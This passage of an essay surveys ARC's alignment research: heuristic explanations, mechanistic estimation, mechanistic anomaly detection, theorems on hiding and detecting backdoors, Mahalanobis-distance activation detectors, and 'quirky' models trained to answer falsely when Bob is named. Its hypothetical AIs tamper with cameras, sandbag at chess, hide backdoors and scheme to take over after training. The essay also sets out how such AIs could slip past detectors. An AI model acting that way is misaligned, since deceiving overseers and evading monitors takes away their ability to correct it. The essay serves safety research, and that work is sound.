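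ARC illustrates this with a logic circuit that has eight inputs. The inputs feed into a top half and a bottom half, and an OR gate combines their outputs. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible input combinations.

| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
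| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each TRUE is as surprising as a coin landing heads. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of its four possible inputs, so noticing that the last gate is an OR cuts the total by more than half and takes only one bit to describe. The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 more bits to describe and lowers the total by less than a tenth of a bit. But together with the pattern of AND and OR gates, it shows that the bottom half always gives the opposite answer to the top half. One half must therefore be TRUE, which fully explains the output. An automated search could easily miss this explanation because the pattern of NOT gates gains so little by itself.

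Surprise accounting also gives a principled reason, of the sort Conee and Feldman demanded, to prefer broader descriptions of mechanisms to very narrow ones. If a description is so narrow that each case needs its own clause, the clauses use about as many bits as they save. ARC does accept a lookup table as an explanation when a network has memorised facts and no other explanation takes fewer bits in total. A good score shows only that an explanation accounts for the behaviour, which could still be wrong. The best explanation of the human simulator, for example, would account perfectly for its false answers.

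### Estimating without extrapolating

Sampling is the obvious alternative to a heuristic argument. If we run a circuit on 1,000 random inputs and it outputs 1 every time, we have strong evidence that it nearly always outputs 1. Christiano and colleagues concede that this is more convincing than a heuristic argument, because no overlooked consideration could overturn it. But sampling doesn't show why the circuit behaves as it does, and we would get the same result if someone had scrambled the circuit's structure without changing its outputs.

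ARC wants *mechanistic* estimates, meaning estimates that follow from the structure of the network. It has no formal definition of the word, but one of its researchers, in a personal overview of ARC's agenda, gives the working rule that we should never assume unseen behaviour resembles behaviour we have seen. The rule applies to the whole network, to each of its parts, and to anything we calculate from them.

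His example is to estimate an average score over the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, which is about 1.07 billion. A number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, so 12, which is 2 × 2 × 3, scores −1. If we work out the scores of *m* = 1,000 numbers and find 520 positive and 480 negative, they add up to 40. A sampling estimate divides this total by the number of cases checked and gives 40/1,000 = 0.04. A mechanistic estimate starts from the presumption that positive and negative scores are equally common and unrelated to one another. We therefore expect the remaining scores to add up to zero, so we divide 40 by all 2³⁰ numbers and get about 0.00000004.

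Only the extrapolation breaks the rule, not the random choice of the 1,000 numbers. If the presumption of independence were false here, ARC would expect to find an argument showing why, which a mechanistic estimator could use to correct its estimate.

Suppose the score records whether a model answers a question correctly. The rule then forbids the inference from checked answers to unchecked ones that sampling relies on. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a program that outputs 1 on each of 100 checked inputs, where the only available argument suggests that its average output is 0. If there are 2ⁿ possible inputs, the mechanistic estimate of the average is 100/2ⁿ, while sampling would give 1. By the same reasoning, 300 correct answers count only for those 300 questions until somebody explains why the model gets them right.

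A random sample is good evidence about the population it came from, but ARC is worried about networks that training has shaped to look good on whatever people observe, and about failures too rare to turn up in any sample. A mechanistic estimate can avoid relying on samples. We estimated the adding routine's error rate on 240-digit sums from its three-column limit and the presumption that digits are independent, without trying any long sums or relying on its correct answers to short ones.

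### The Matching Sampling Principle

A ban on extrapolation would be hard to defend if it made estimates much worse. Since 2025, ARC has organised its research around the conjecture that a ban need not do this. The conjecture, called the *Matching Sampling Principle*, is that for any kind of network there is a mechanistic estimator that does at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computing. The estimator may use the weights and an explanation of the network that is roughly no longer than the list of weights. If it uses as much computing as 10,000 runs of the network, its squared error should be no larger than the expected squared error from averaging 10,000 random outputs.

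As stated, the principle has a loophole, because the "explanation" could simply contain the answer. ARC closes it by requiring one explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network. A stricter version also requires an algorithm to find the explanation in about the time it takes to train the network.

ARC expects an estimator that always does at least as well as sampling to do far better than sampling when a network has a lot of structure. For example, suppose a monitor raises an alarm only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of an alarm is 10⁻¹⁸, so measuring it directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples. If we know the conditions are independent, we can estimate each probability separately, with about three million samples in all, and multiply them. ARC expects explanations of real networks to be as large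 and unreadable as the networks themselves, but an algorithm would use them, so no person needs to understand them.

The conjecture comes from a belief that ARC calls the *no-coincidence principle*, which holds that if a network or a mathematical object does something that would be extremely unlikely by chance, there must be a structural reason. Christiano and colleagues offer some support from number theory. They sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in the field and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures, though they warn against taking the figure too seriously. Most mathematicians also believe the Hadamard conjecture, which says that certain square grids of +1s and −1s exist, but ARC's researchers looked for a simple heuristic argument for it and found none.

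ARC has also proposed a computational version of the principle, meant to help measure the limits of interpretability. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose random neural networks as a test case for it. They prove that wide random networks have nearly independent outputs when the function applied at each neuron is nonlinear and averages to zero over Gaussian inputs. Tanh meets this condition, as does a suitably shifted ReLU, but ordinary ReLU does not. Because their outputs are nearly independent, such networks are a natural "no structure" baseline to compare a surprising network against.

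### What works for random networks

The clearest success so far is the algorithm by Wu and colleagues. They prove that, for networks of a fixed depth, it reaches a given accuracy faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof assumes random weights, polynomial activation functions, and a fairly strict accuracy target.

They also tested it on random ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer, using about 17 billion samples per network to establish the right answer. For the same number of arithmetic operations, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and between 10 and 100 with four. With eight, the algorithm did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants, though the theory implies that it would beat sampling again in wider networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*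 adds that the algorithm often takes longer to run than sampling, because ARC has not optimised the code for the hardware.

The results on rare events matter more for safety. Wu and colleagues changed the networks so that the average output was the probability of an unusual event, and gave the algorithm about as much computing as 5,695 samples would use. Sampling with that much computing is useless for events much rarer than one in 5,695, because the samples will probably include none. The algorithm's typical error was under 30% for events 100 times rarer than one in 5,695, or about two in a million.

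These estimates are for untrained networks. In a wide random network, each neuron adds up many small and nearly unrelated contributions, so its input is close to Gaussian and a few low-order cumulants describe it well. But training can make a network depend on particular combinations of neurons, like the three bits whose connection didn't show up in any pair. A layer of 256 neurons has about 2.8 million different groups of three, which a computer can handle, but nearly 3 × 10¹⁷ groups of ten, so an estimator for a trained network would need a way to identify the groups that matter.

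ARC compares its position to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case. The inductive step would be an algorithm that updates the explanation each time training adjusts the weights, so that the explanation always identifies the combinations worth tracking. In 2025, ARC reported what it called substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the last layer of weights is trained, but it had not solved even that case. The researcher who wrote the overview says ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of finding structure and using it. He adds that continued failure on simple examples would be a huge red flag.

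### Can anyone find the explanation?

ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* calls finding these explanations the main technical risk in the programme. Its argument for optimism is that once we can score explanations, finding one is a search problem much like training, and we could do both at once. If the explanation were always smaller than the network, finding it should be no harder than training the network.

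However, an explanation can be larger than the thing it explains. The Game of Life is a simulation in which cells on a grid turn on and off according to rules that fit in about 200 bits. Some correlations between distant cells occur because small patterns called gliders travel between them, but others might depend on much larger patterns that take more bits to describe than the rules. ARC argues that such a pattern produces a noticeable correlation only if it often arises by chance in the simulation, in which case a search as large as the simulation should find it. This argument is plausible but covers one example, and ARC presents the general claim as a conjecture.

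A deliberately hidden mechanism would be even harder to find. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from running it. If a network's weights hid its structure this well, no efficient analysis of the finished network could uncover it. ARC therefore plans to watch training from the beginning and record each piece of structure as it forms. A developer that builds new products by adjusting a network it trained years earlier might then have to train a new one from scratch.

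A researcher who left ARC in January 2025 raised a different objection, which he thought was the most likely place for the approach to fail. Some of what a network does has no explanation inside the network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the words occurred together in its training data, and a sensible explanation has to accept this as a brute fact, or *empirical regularity*. But if we could also accept "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to" as a brute fact, the explanation would be worthless. He saw no principled way to decide which regularities an explanation may accept.

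He also did not see how to decide what deserves explaining, a problem known as *capacity allocation*. For example, a model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity accounts for both. A method that rewards deep explanations might use all its capacity rediscovering Newton's theory and leave a dangerous behaviour unexamined. An explanation can also be too shallow to help. "The cameras will show a diamond because a competent system wants them to" is true whether the system is guarding the diamond or tampering with the cameras.

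He put the chance that ARC's full plan would succeed at about zero, and understood that his colleagues usually gave it 10–20%.

ARC's researchers have since changed their plan, which partly answers this. They no longer intend to accept any fact about the network's own computation without explanation. In a purely formal setting, such as chess or a programming language, they now hope to explain everything. Wu and colleagues note that if their version of the conjecture is true, we could estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play. ARC also no longer expects to choose which behaviours to explain. A single explanation would cover the structure that the network learned in training, and the estimator would handle unimportant details by using more computation on them.

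That leaves brute facts about the outside world, which an estimator has to learn from data. ARC's overview defends learning these by ordinary sampling because training may have optimised the network to fool us, whereas nobody has optimised nature to do so. To keep bad behaviour from being treated as a fact about the world, ARC's researchers want the facts to be as simple as possible. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself.

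I find this reply more convincing on empirical regularities than on capacity allocation, because we still have to choose which facts about the world to learn. ARC proposes learning whichever facts help predict the network's performance, since the network itself could learn them only through their effect on its performance. The researchers say they could test this fairly quickly once they can explain trained networks in purely formal settings, which they can't yet do.

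## How would a heuristic explanation be used to vet a new answer?

Even if ARC could find a heuristic explanation of a network's behavior on a trusted set, we would still need a rule for deciding whether that explanation covers a new answer. Christiano sketched such a rule in 2022, in ARC's follow-up to the vault example. Nobody has turned the sketch into a working detector, and most of the debate since has been about good answers it would reject and bad ones it would accept.

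### The formal statement

Christiano's version of the problem has three ingredients:

- a function *f*, which combines the network with some property of its output and returns a number;
- a training set *D*, on which *f* varies around its average, E[*f*];
- a new input, *x*\*.

In the vault, *f* could measure how safe the diamond looks in the forecast. For a model that writes proofs, it could be the score that graders would give each proof. *D* plays the part of the trusted set. The task is to work out how much of the deviation

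*f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*]

comes from the normal reasons, meaning the ones that explain why *f* varies on *D*, and how much comes from new ones.

For example, suppose that *f* is the sum of two internal quantities, *u* and *v*. On the trusted set, *u* ranges from 0 to 1 with an average of 0.5, and *v* is always 0, so *f* averages 0.5 and *u* is the only normal reason for it to vary. If a new input gives *u* = 0.6 and *v* = 0.4, then *f* is 1.0, which is 0.5 above its average. The normal reason, *u*, accounts for 0.1 of this deviation, and *v* accounts for the other 0.4. Someone who looked only at *f* would notice nothing unusual, because *f* also reaches 1.0 on the trusted set.

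Real networks rarely split into a sum like this, so ARC hoped to use heuristic explanations to divide the credit in more complicated cases.

The statement is about variation because a network may use the same parts for good and bad behaviour. ARC imagines a network that predicts videos but whose goal is to produce paperclips. During training it predicts accurately in order to survive, but after deployment it makes false predictions that help a robot rebellion. It uses the same model of the world both times, but in training its answers vary with what it represents as true, and in deployment they vary with what would help the rebellion.

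Whether a wrong answer passes can depend on the choice of *f*. The adding routine, for example, loses track of carries that travel more than three columns. If *f* is 1 whenever the routine returns a string of digits, it is 1 for the same reason on short and long numbers, so the wrong answer to 9,999 + 1 passes. If *f* is 1 only when the routine returns the true sum, the explanation has to rely on carries staying within that limit, so it doesn't apply to 9,999 + 1. But we can define *f* this way only because we have an independent definition of a correct sum. For most unchecked answers, we would have to use something like graders' approval, and we could only hope that graders usually approved answers because they were true.

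### Assuming the worst about rare reasons

An explanation of a large network would probably contain many separate reasons, and some of them could be bad. A few fooled cameras may have slipped into the trusted set, for example. Even if none did, the best explanation of the network may give tampering a small probability. ARC's rule doesn't require anyone to know which reasons are bad, only how common they could be in total:

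1. Find an explanation of the behaviour on the trusted set, and break it down into reasons.
2. Choose a number ε that is larger than the share of the behaviour that bad reasons could account for.
3. List every *sub-explanation*, meaning every selection of the reasons, that still accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour. Any of these could be the full set of good reasons, so ARC calls them "plausibly good".
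4. Work out how much of the behaviour on the new input each plausibly good sub-explanation accounts for. The lowest figure is the input's score, and a low score raises an alarm.

Suppose graders have accepted a model's proofs for three reasons: the model derived the result step by step (A, 0.60 of accepted proofs), correctly adapted a known proof (B, 0.395), or wrote something persuasive that hid a gap (C, 0.005). If ε is 0.01, a plausibly good sub-explanation has to account for at least 0.99 of the accepted proofs. We can leave out C, because A and B together account for 0.995. We need both A and B, because the total would be only 0.605 without B and 0.40 without A.

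If graders would accept a new proof because of C, the sub-explanation made up of A and B accounts for none of that acceptance, so the score is 0. The detector then flags the proof without anyone having to recognise C as the bad reason. If graders would accept a new proof because of B, every plausibly good sub-explanation fully accounts for the acceptance, and the proof passes with a score of 1.

The rule also flags rare but harmless reasons. Suppose some proofs counted under B used an unusual but valid technique, D. The shares are then 0.60 for A, 0.387 for B, 0.008 for D and 0.005 for C.

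| Reasons kept | Share of accepted proofs | Plausibly good at ε = 0.01? | Accounts for a proof due to C? | Accounts for a proof due to D? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 1.000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A, B, D | 0.995 | Yes | No | Yes |
| A, B, C | 0.992 | Yes | Yes | No |
| A, B | 0.987 | No | – | – |

One plausibly good sub-explanation fails to account for proofs due to C, and another fails to account for proofs due to D. Both kinds of proof therefore score 0, and flagging the proofs due to D is a false alarm.

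Lowering ε to 0.006 would fix this example, because we could no longer leave out D. But if D's share were 0.004, any ε large enough to cover C would also let us leave out D. ARC gives an extreme case in which ε is one in a billion and the image of the diamond stays steady for a billion equally common reasons. Each reason is then rare enough to leave out, so every input looks suspicious. ARC considered such false alarms mild and manageable, and proposed either making ε small enough or having the AI choose plans that work for the various normal reasons about as often as in the trusted set.

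A smaller ε needs more evidence, though. By the rule of thumb from earlier, an ε of 0.1% requires about 3,000 randomly chosen cases with nothing wrong, while an ε of 1% requires about 300. Reviewers have to establish how each answer came about, as well as whether it was right. An ε that is too small is also dangerous. If C had really accounted for 2% of the accepted proofs, the rule with ε at 1% would have treated C as an indispensable normal reason and passed every proof that relied on it.

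The rule also depends on how freely we can divide up an explanation. ARC wants selecting reasons to be like picking terms out of a sum. If we could instead define a reason as "A, except on this particular input", we could leave out any input with almost no loss to the explanation, and the rule would flag everything. A detector built on explanations would need to solve this problem, which is the problem of grain again.

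### Good solutions that look suspicious

ARC was more worried about another kind of false alarm. Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the trusted cases, but then a thief turns up and the AI stops him with a clever defence. The diamond looks safe on camera because it is safe, but not for any reason found in the trusted set. A detector sensitive enough to tell the defence from tampering may also be able to tell it from an ordinary quiet night, and would then flag it too. The same problem would arise if a theorem-proving model used a new method of proof, so a detector may be most likely to reject the results that people most want from such a model.

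David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher who gave the organisation's full plan almost no chance, makes this objection in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025). In his example, a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to take the diamond, and the AI builds its own swarm, which shoots them down before they leave the vault. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any boundary would class this defence as normal and sensor tampering as anomalous. He suspects that even a slightly different type of drill would set off the alarm. Others at ARC expected false alarms only in more outlandish cases, but he doubts that anyone can settle the disagreement without an algorithm to discuss.

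In a 2023 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Mark Xu of ARC gave reasons to hope for fewer false alarms. A network that has learned to add would count as using the same mechanism on larger numbers than it has ever seen if it still applied the same algorithm. Similarly, an AI journalist covering a coup for the first time could still be describing what its cameras show, as it always has. It would become anomalous if it started making things up.

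Filan replied that some new situations call for new thinking, such as a military commander's first mutiny. We could describe the commander's reasoning so generally that it stays the same. But at that level of generality, an AI that has been waiting for a chance to seize power is also doing the same thing as before when it takes that chance. Xu called this an extremely valid objection.

Xu also distinguished cases that come from the same distribution as the trusted set from cases that don't. For the same distribution, he thought it acceptable to flag anything new. With a million trusted cases, a mechanism that comes up much more often than once in a million cases has almost certainly appeared already, so he expected a false alarm rate of around one in a million. This holds for any one mechanism, but rare mechanisms can add up. With 10,000 harmless mechanisms, each with a probability of one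 in a million, about 37% would be missing from the trusted set, and the false alarm rate would be nearly 0.4%. That may still be acceptable. But unchecked questions usually come from a different distribution, where Xu's argument doesn't limit the false alarm rate.

ARC had two practical responses. An AI restricted to familiar mechanisms might still achieve things no person could, and in some applications it is enough to flag an unusual case for people to review. Neither response helps much with an answer that people can't check even after an alarm. ARC accepted that eliciting a model's knowledge in the vault example requires the method to work in new situations, and it put most of its hope in adding a sensor.

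### Adding a second sensor

With only one camera, checking that "the diamond looks safe for the normal reason" can't separate the diamond being safe from the events that led up to it. A second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond, makes it possible to look for the point where the causes of the two readings meet. On a quiet night or after a successful defence, both readings are good because the diamond is safe. After a theft with tampering, each reading is good because the robber interfered with that sensor.

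The correlation between the sensors contains this information. Suppose the diamond is safe in 90% of the trusted cases and both sensors always report its condition correctly. Both readings are then good 90% of the time, whereas independent sensors would both be good 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. The covariance is the difference, 0.09, and it comes entirely from variation in whether the diamond is safe.

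ARC's modified rule again looks for the plausibly good sub-explanation that accounts for as little as possible, but the sub-explanation must account for nearly all of the correlation on the trusted set and for each of the two readings separately on the new input. The rule then measures how much of the agreement between the new readings this sub-explanation accounts for.

- **After a clever defence,** the sub-explanation has to include the link from the defence to the diamond's safety, or it couldn't account for either reading. It already has to include the link from safety to the correlation, because that is what explains the trusted set. Together these account for the agreement, and the case passes.
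- **After tampering,** the sub-explanation can include a link from the robber to the camera and another from the robber to the plate, and leave out the link from the robber to the correlation. It then accounts for each reading but not for their agreement, and the detector raises an alarm.

ARC thought this repair plausible for simple explanations like cumulant propagation, but put the details aside until it knew more about how its explanations would work. The repair also needs two sensors whose readings have the right common cause. For a proof, the two readings might be approval from two graders. If both graders respond to how convincing the proof is, its persuasiveness is the common cause of their approval, and a persuasive false proof would pass. A useful pair of sensors would have to respond to truth in different ways, as a human referee and a numerical test of the theorem might.

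### Deleting parts of a plan

ARC's later proposal for distinguishing harmless surprises from tampering, as Matolcsi describes it, relies on tampering being fragile. If an AI has faked the pictures from two cameras and we delete half of its actions, one camera may show the diamond while the other shows an empty plinth. If the AI was honestly guarding the diamond, the same deletion might let a thief escape with it, but the cameras would still agree. A predictor would therefore forecast the results of many partial versions of a plan, and we would reject the plan if any gave an incoherent picture.

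Matolcsi thinks this could be useful in some cases, but he has doubts. The proposal needs a way of deleting parts of a plan that people can't read, and he doesn't see why heuristic explanations would be especially good at this. The number of partial plans also doubles with each action, reaching about 10¹⁵ for a plan with 50 actions, though he expects that an efficient search could handle this.

An AI could also hire people to tamper with the cameras. Removing half of the hiring steps would probably leave either a complete fake or no fake. One answer is to delete parts of the explanation instead, such as "the hired people will tamper with one camera". Matolcsi never understood how this would work. An honest defence also depends on facts such as the constancy of gravity, and he has no idea whether the picture would stay coherent without them.

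Finally, a robber might tamper with the cameras. If the AI protects both the diamond and all the cameras, deleting half of its work leaves some cameras exposed. The forecast is then incoherent, and the detector rejects an honest plan. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution.

The proposal has no obvious counterpart for written answers, because deleting half the steps of a proof ruins it whether or not the proof was valid.

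### Comparing a fast model with a slow one

Much of the difficulty comes from having no definition of a bad anomaly. ARC often worked on a special case that has one, which it calls *safe distillation*. Developers have a trusted model, T, that answers questions by reasoning at great length. They train a more capable model, U, to give the same answers much faster, but they fear that U will behave well only until it is deployed. An anomaly is any case in which U's answer differs from the one T would have given. Running T would check any answer, but the detector can't do that because it has only about as much time as it takes to run U.

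Matolcsi agrees that this problem is strictly easier than MAD in general, but doesn't see how having T would help solve it. ARC's vague plan was to find parts of U that correspond to parts of T and use them to predict T's answer. In his counterexample, U is a very good chess network and T is the *minimax* algorithm, which finds the best move by working through every possible continuation. The two often choose the same move, but he can't imagine matching a network's activations with steps of an exhaustive search. If T can also search the web or consult people, the reason it agrees with U will include facts about the web's contents, which analyzing the two models couldn't reveal.

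In the discussion of his post *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano describes what an explanation of a chess network should make possible without any such matching. It should let us estimate how often the network wins without playing the games out. If the network deliberately plays badly in certain positions, the estimate should fall there, because the explanation has to include whatever makes the network play well or badly. We would learn only that the network's chances had dropped, not that it "is not trying".

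The same method could apply to an AI attempting to seize power. We would estimate the probability that an investigation would turn up something terrible, and expect it to jump when the attempt began. This fails if the AI could also deceive the investigators. Christiano says we would then have to return to the problem of referring to the causes of our observations and not just the observations. So the method covers only cases where a slow check would give the right answer.

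### A schemer that acts for its usual reason

Filan put a different case to Xu, in which an AI consults the same plan every day. The plan is to behave well until day 50 and then take over the world. Training lasts only 40 days. On day 50 the AI checks the date and follows its plan, as it has done every day, so it isn't clear that its mechanism has changed.

Xu replied that a proper explanation of the good behaviour would have to account for the date check. It would have to include the assumption that the check always gives the same result, since that is why a system with a takeover plan never took over during training. The assumption is false on day 50, so the detector can flag the case without working out what the AI is about to do. Xu recognised that such a detector may also flag harmless changes in things that were constant during training. For example, a model trained entirely before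 2024 would set it off on 1 January 2024.

Matolcsi doubts that we can define the AI's usual reason with the right breadth. A narrow definition brings back false alarms. Under a broad one, a schemer that turns on its developers is still acting for its usual reason, which is to do whatever most helps it gain power. It may also have committed small, unnoticed acts of sabotage during training, in which case betrayal would not be new.

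ARC's rule can pass or reject a betrayal, depending on how the explanation is divided. If a single reason, "the AI does what helps it gain power", accounts for all of the good behaviour on the trusted set, no plausibly good sub-explanation can leave it out, so a betrayal scores 1 and passes. If the explanation says that behaving well helps the AI gain power *while people can still stop it*, it doesn't cover the betrayal, which scores 0. Xu's reply therefore works if the explanation is detailed enough to include the condition that changes. Nobody has shown that a search for good explanations would produce that much detail, and no amount of detail would help if sabotage made up more than ε of the trusted set.

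### When is detection possible at all?

These objections assume that the two mechanisms differ in a way a detector could find. But two mechanisms might be clearly distinct and yet impossible to tell apart efficiently. The closest example ARC has found is the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test a number *n*, we choose a smaller number *a* at random and check whether *aⁿ* leaves the remainder *a* when divided by *n*. Every prime passes and nearly all other numbers fail, but the *Carmichael numbers* are not prime and still pass for every choice of *a*.

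A number *n* passes the Fermat test for every *a* when no prime divides it more than once and, for each prime *p* that divides it, *p* − 1 divides *n* − 1. If *n* is prime, this is trivial, because the only such *p* is *n* itself. The number 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 passes for a different reason, because 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560. Someone who knew only the Fermat test and searched for a prime with some rare extra property might end up with a Carmichael number such as 561, just as someone who searches for plans that look good on camera might end up with one that involves tampering.

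Better tests can separate primes from Carmichael numbers, so this isn't a true counterexample. But people used the Fermat test long before they had better ones, and ARC sees no obvious way to derive the better tests from it automatically. Christiano knew of no case where clearly distinct mechanisms lacked an efficient test to separate them. Even so, he gave only about a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. If no such version holds, MAD can't solve the problem alone, and developers would have to rely on something else, such as sensors that are very hard to fool.

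ARC does have theorems about a simpler problem. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, describe a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function, which answers 0 or 1 to each input.
2. Chance picks one input from the distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker, who now knows the trigger, chooses a backdoored function. It has to give a different answer from the original on the trigger, and may differ from it on at most a share ε of all inputs. (This ε is unrelated to the share of bad reasons above.)
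4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which. The defender can see the function's full description.

The trigger must be chosen at random. If attackers could choose it, they could take any two functions that disagree on one input and call either one the original, and no defender could do better than guessing.

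Whether the defender can win depends on how flexible the functions are, as measured by their *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs on which they can produce every possible pattern of answers. For a neural network, this is roughly the number of parameters. With unlimited computing power, the defender's chance of failure is proportional to the VC dimension multiplied by ε, the share of inputs the backdoor changes, up to the one half that comes from guessing. Detection is therefore reliable only if ε is small compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension.

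The defender learns a fresh copy of the function from a sample of its answers, repeats this several times, and runs the copies on the suspicious input. If most of them disagree with the function itself, the defender flags the input. Suppose the function class has a VC dimension of 1,000 and the backdoor changes one answer in ten million. A sample of 100,000 answers is enough to predict new answers with an error rate of at most 1%, and has at most a 1% chance of including an answer that the backdoor changed. The copies therefore usually give the answer the function would have given without the backdoor. If the backdoor changed one answer in 1,000, such a sample would contain about 100 changed answers, and a sample small enough to avoid them would be too small to learn the function from.

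The results are less encouraging when the defender has limited computing power. Christiano and colleagues prove, under standard kinds of cryptographic assumption, that an attacker can hide a backdoor in a general logic circuit so well that no efficient defender does noticeably better than chance, even when given the whole circuit and the trigger. But an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that we can learn efficiently, and for some classes that we can't.

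Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, are an especially easy case. On uniformly random inputs, the defender can detect a backdoor from the length of the path an input takes, which requires no more time than running the tree once. In a tree with 1,000 end points, fewer than one random input in 2,000 takes a path of more than 20 questions. If a backdoor changes the answer on at most one input in 2⁴⁵, the trigger's paths through the original and backdoored trees must together contain at least 45 questions. The original path almost always has 20 or fewer, so the backdoored path almost always has at least 25. A defender who flags paths longer than 20 will therefore nearly always be right. This is a small example of what MAD is supposed to do, since the defender examines how the tree reached its answer and needs no copies of the function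 for comparison.

ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains why the theorems don't transfer directly to AI systems that misbehave on purpose. Learning fresh copies works because the trigger is random and the samples will probably miss it. A scheming model would choose its moment by careful reasoning, and new models trained in the same way might also become schemers. In ordinary training nobody deliberately hides a mechanism with cryptography, but people still can't read most trained networks. ARC finds it somewhat encouraging that a defender with the attacker's secret key could easily detect the hidden backdoor. Watching training from the start, as ARC plans to, might give a developer a similar advantage.

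### ARC's present position

The backdoor game is precise enough to prove theorems about, but it isn't a formal version of MAD, which ARC still described as informally defined when it summarised the results. ARC suggested changes that would bring the game closer to the real problem, such as letting the attacker choose the trigger subject to some condition that takes a lot of computation to check.

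In June 2026 the ARC researcher Michael Winer listed five ingredients of ARC's plan and marked mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) as optional. Speaking for himself, he wrote that nobody had turned the hope behind it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone provided serious evidence for one. He couldn't begin to say how MAD would work, and his impression was that nobody else at ARC could either. Many of his colleagues were still optimistic, but they had mostly set the work aside while they tried to understand why models perform well. He still thought that a working version would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model finds unintended ways to score well in training.

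The rest of the plan can go ahead without MAD. ARC hopes to estimate how often a model would behave catastrophically and then train it until the estimate is acceptably low. But this estimate is a rate over a whole distribution of inputs, so it wouldn't identify which mechanism produced a particular unchecked answer. The same approach could help estimate *s*, the vetted mechanism's error rate, if researchers could define an error precisely enough.

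Christiano's *Returning to ARC*, written after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, contains no formal conjecture about MAD either. He still believes that explanations will help define training objectives in terms of the causes of what we observe. ARC hasn't worked much on this recently because he thinks the bottleneck is finding explanations at all. He sees less than a 50% chance that finding explanations is tractable, and about a 10% chance that ARC reaches its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

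In reply to a comment on the post, he said that ARC will start with computations whose properties have exact definitions, then move on to observable events that are still easy to define. After that, it will try to refer to something like the diamond itself, as whatever causes a certain pattern in the observations. He has some thoughts about why this should work, but says they are "far from a complete story".

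## How well do detectors that compare activations work?

ARC's detector needs explanations that nobody can yet produce for a trained network. Simpler detectors instead record a network's activations on the trusted set and flag a new input if its activations look unusual by comparison. This assumes that a different mechanism will usually produce statistically different activations. Researchers can run these detectors on existing language models, and have tried them on models deliberately trained to have two ways of answering the same question.

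### Distance from the trusted set

The standard version fits a Gaussian distribution to the trusted activations. This requires their averages, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which contains the variance of each neuron and the covariance of each pair. A new input with activations *x* then gets a score called the *Mahalanobis distance*:

√((*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ))

It measures how far *x* is from the average, relative to how much the trusted activations usually vary in that direction.

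Suppose we record only two neurons. On the trusted set, each averages 0 and has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. If their activations on a new input are *a* and *b*, the formula becomes √((*a*² − 1.6*ab* + *b*²) / 0.36).

| New input | *a* | *b* | Ordinary distance from the average | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 2.11 |
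| Q | 1 | −1 | 1.41 | 3.16 |
| R | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.95 | 3.69 |

Q is nearer the average than P, but it gets a higher score because the two neurons moved in opposite directions, which rarely happens on the trusted set. To flag 1% of trusted inputs, we set the threshold at 3.03, so we flag Q and accept P.

This method can make a normal answer look suspicious. If R is a hard question that the network handles in its usual way, and hard questions drive both neurons higher, R still looks more suspicious than Q. The method would also miss an answer from a completely different mechanism if these two neurons happened to stay near their averages.

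Each layer of Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, outputs 4,096 numbers for each word or part of a word. The covariance matrix for one layer has more than eight million distinct entries, far too many to estimate well from a few hundred trusted examples, so researchers simplify it, for example by ignoring the covariances or keeping only the directions in which the activations vary most.

### Alice and Bob

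Some tests for detectors don't involve backdoors. In *Benchmarks for detecting measurement tampering* (2023), Roger and colleagues generated stories and questions about them. According to Johnston et al., each question had a true answer and a "measurement" of it that could be wrong, much like the camera footage in the vault. The trusted set included only cases where the two agreed, and the task was to detect false measurements in the rest.

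Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, wanted models that had learned the truth and sometimes answered otherwise. They adapted eight language models to each of 12 tasks, which gave 96 "quirky" models. All the questions had two possible answers, such as "true" and "false". If the name Alice appeared in the prompt, training rewarded the correct answer. If the name was Bob, it rewarded the answer from a faulty rule:

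- **Addition:** a sum is right if its first digit is one too high, so 12 + 14 = 36.
- **Hemispheres:** a city is in the Northern Hemisphere if it lies east of the Greenwich meridian.
- **Book authors:** the named author wrote the book if the first name is right.
- **Reviews:** a review is positive if it contains any word from a list of about 2,000 positive words.

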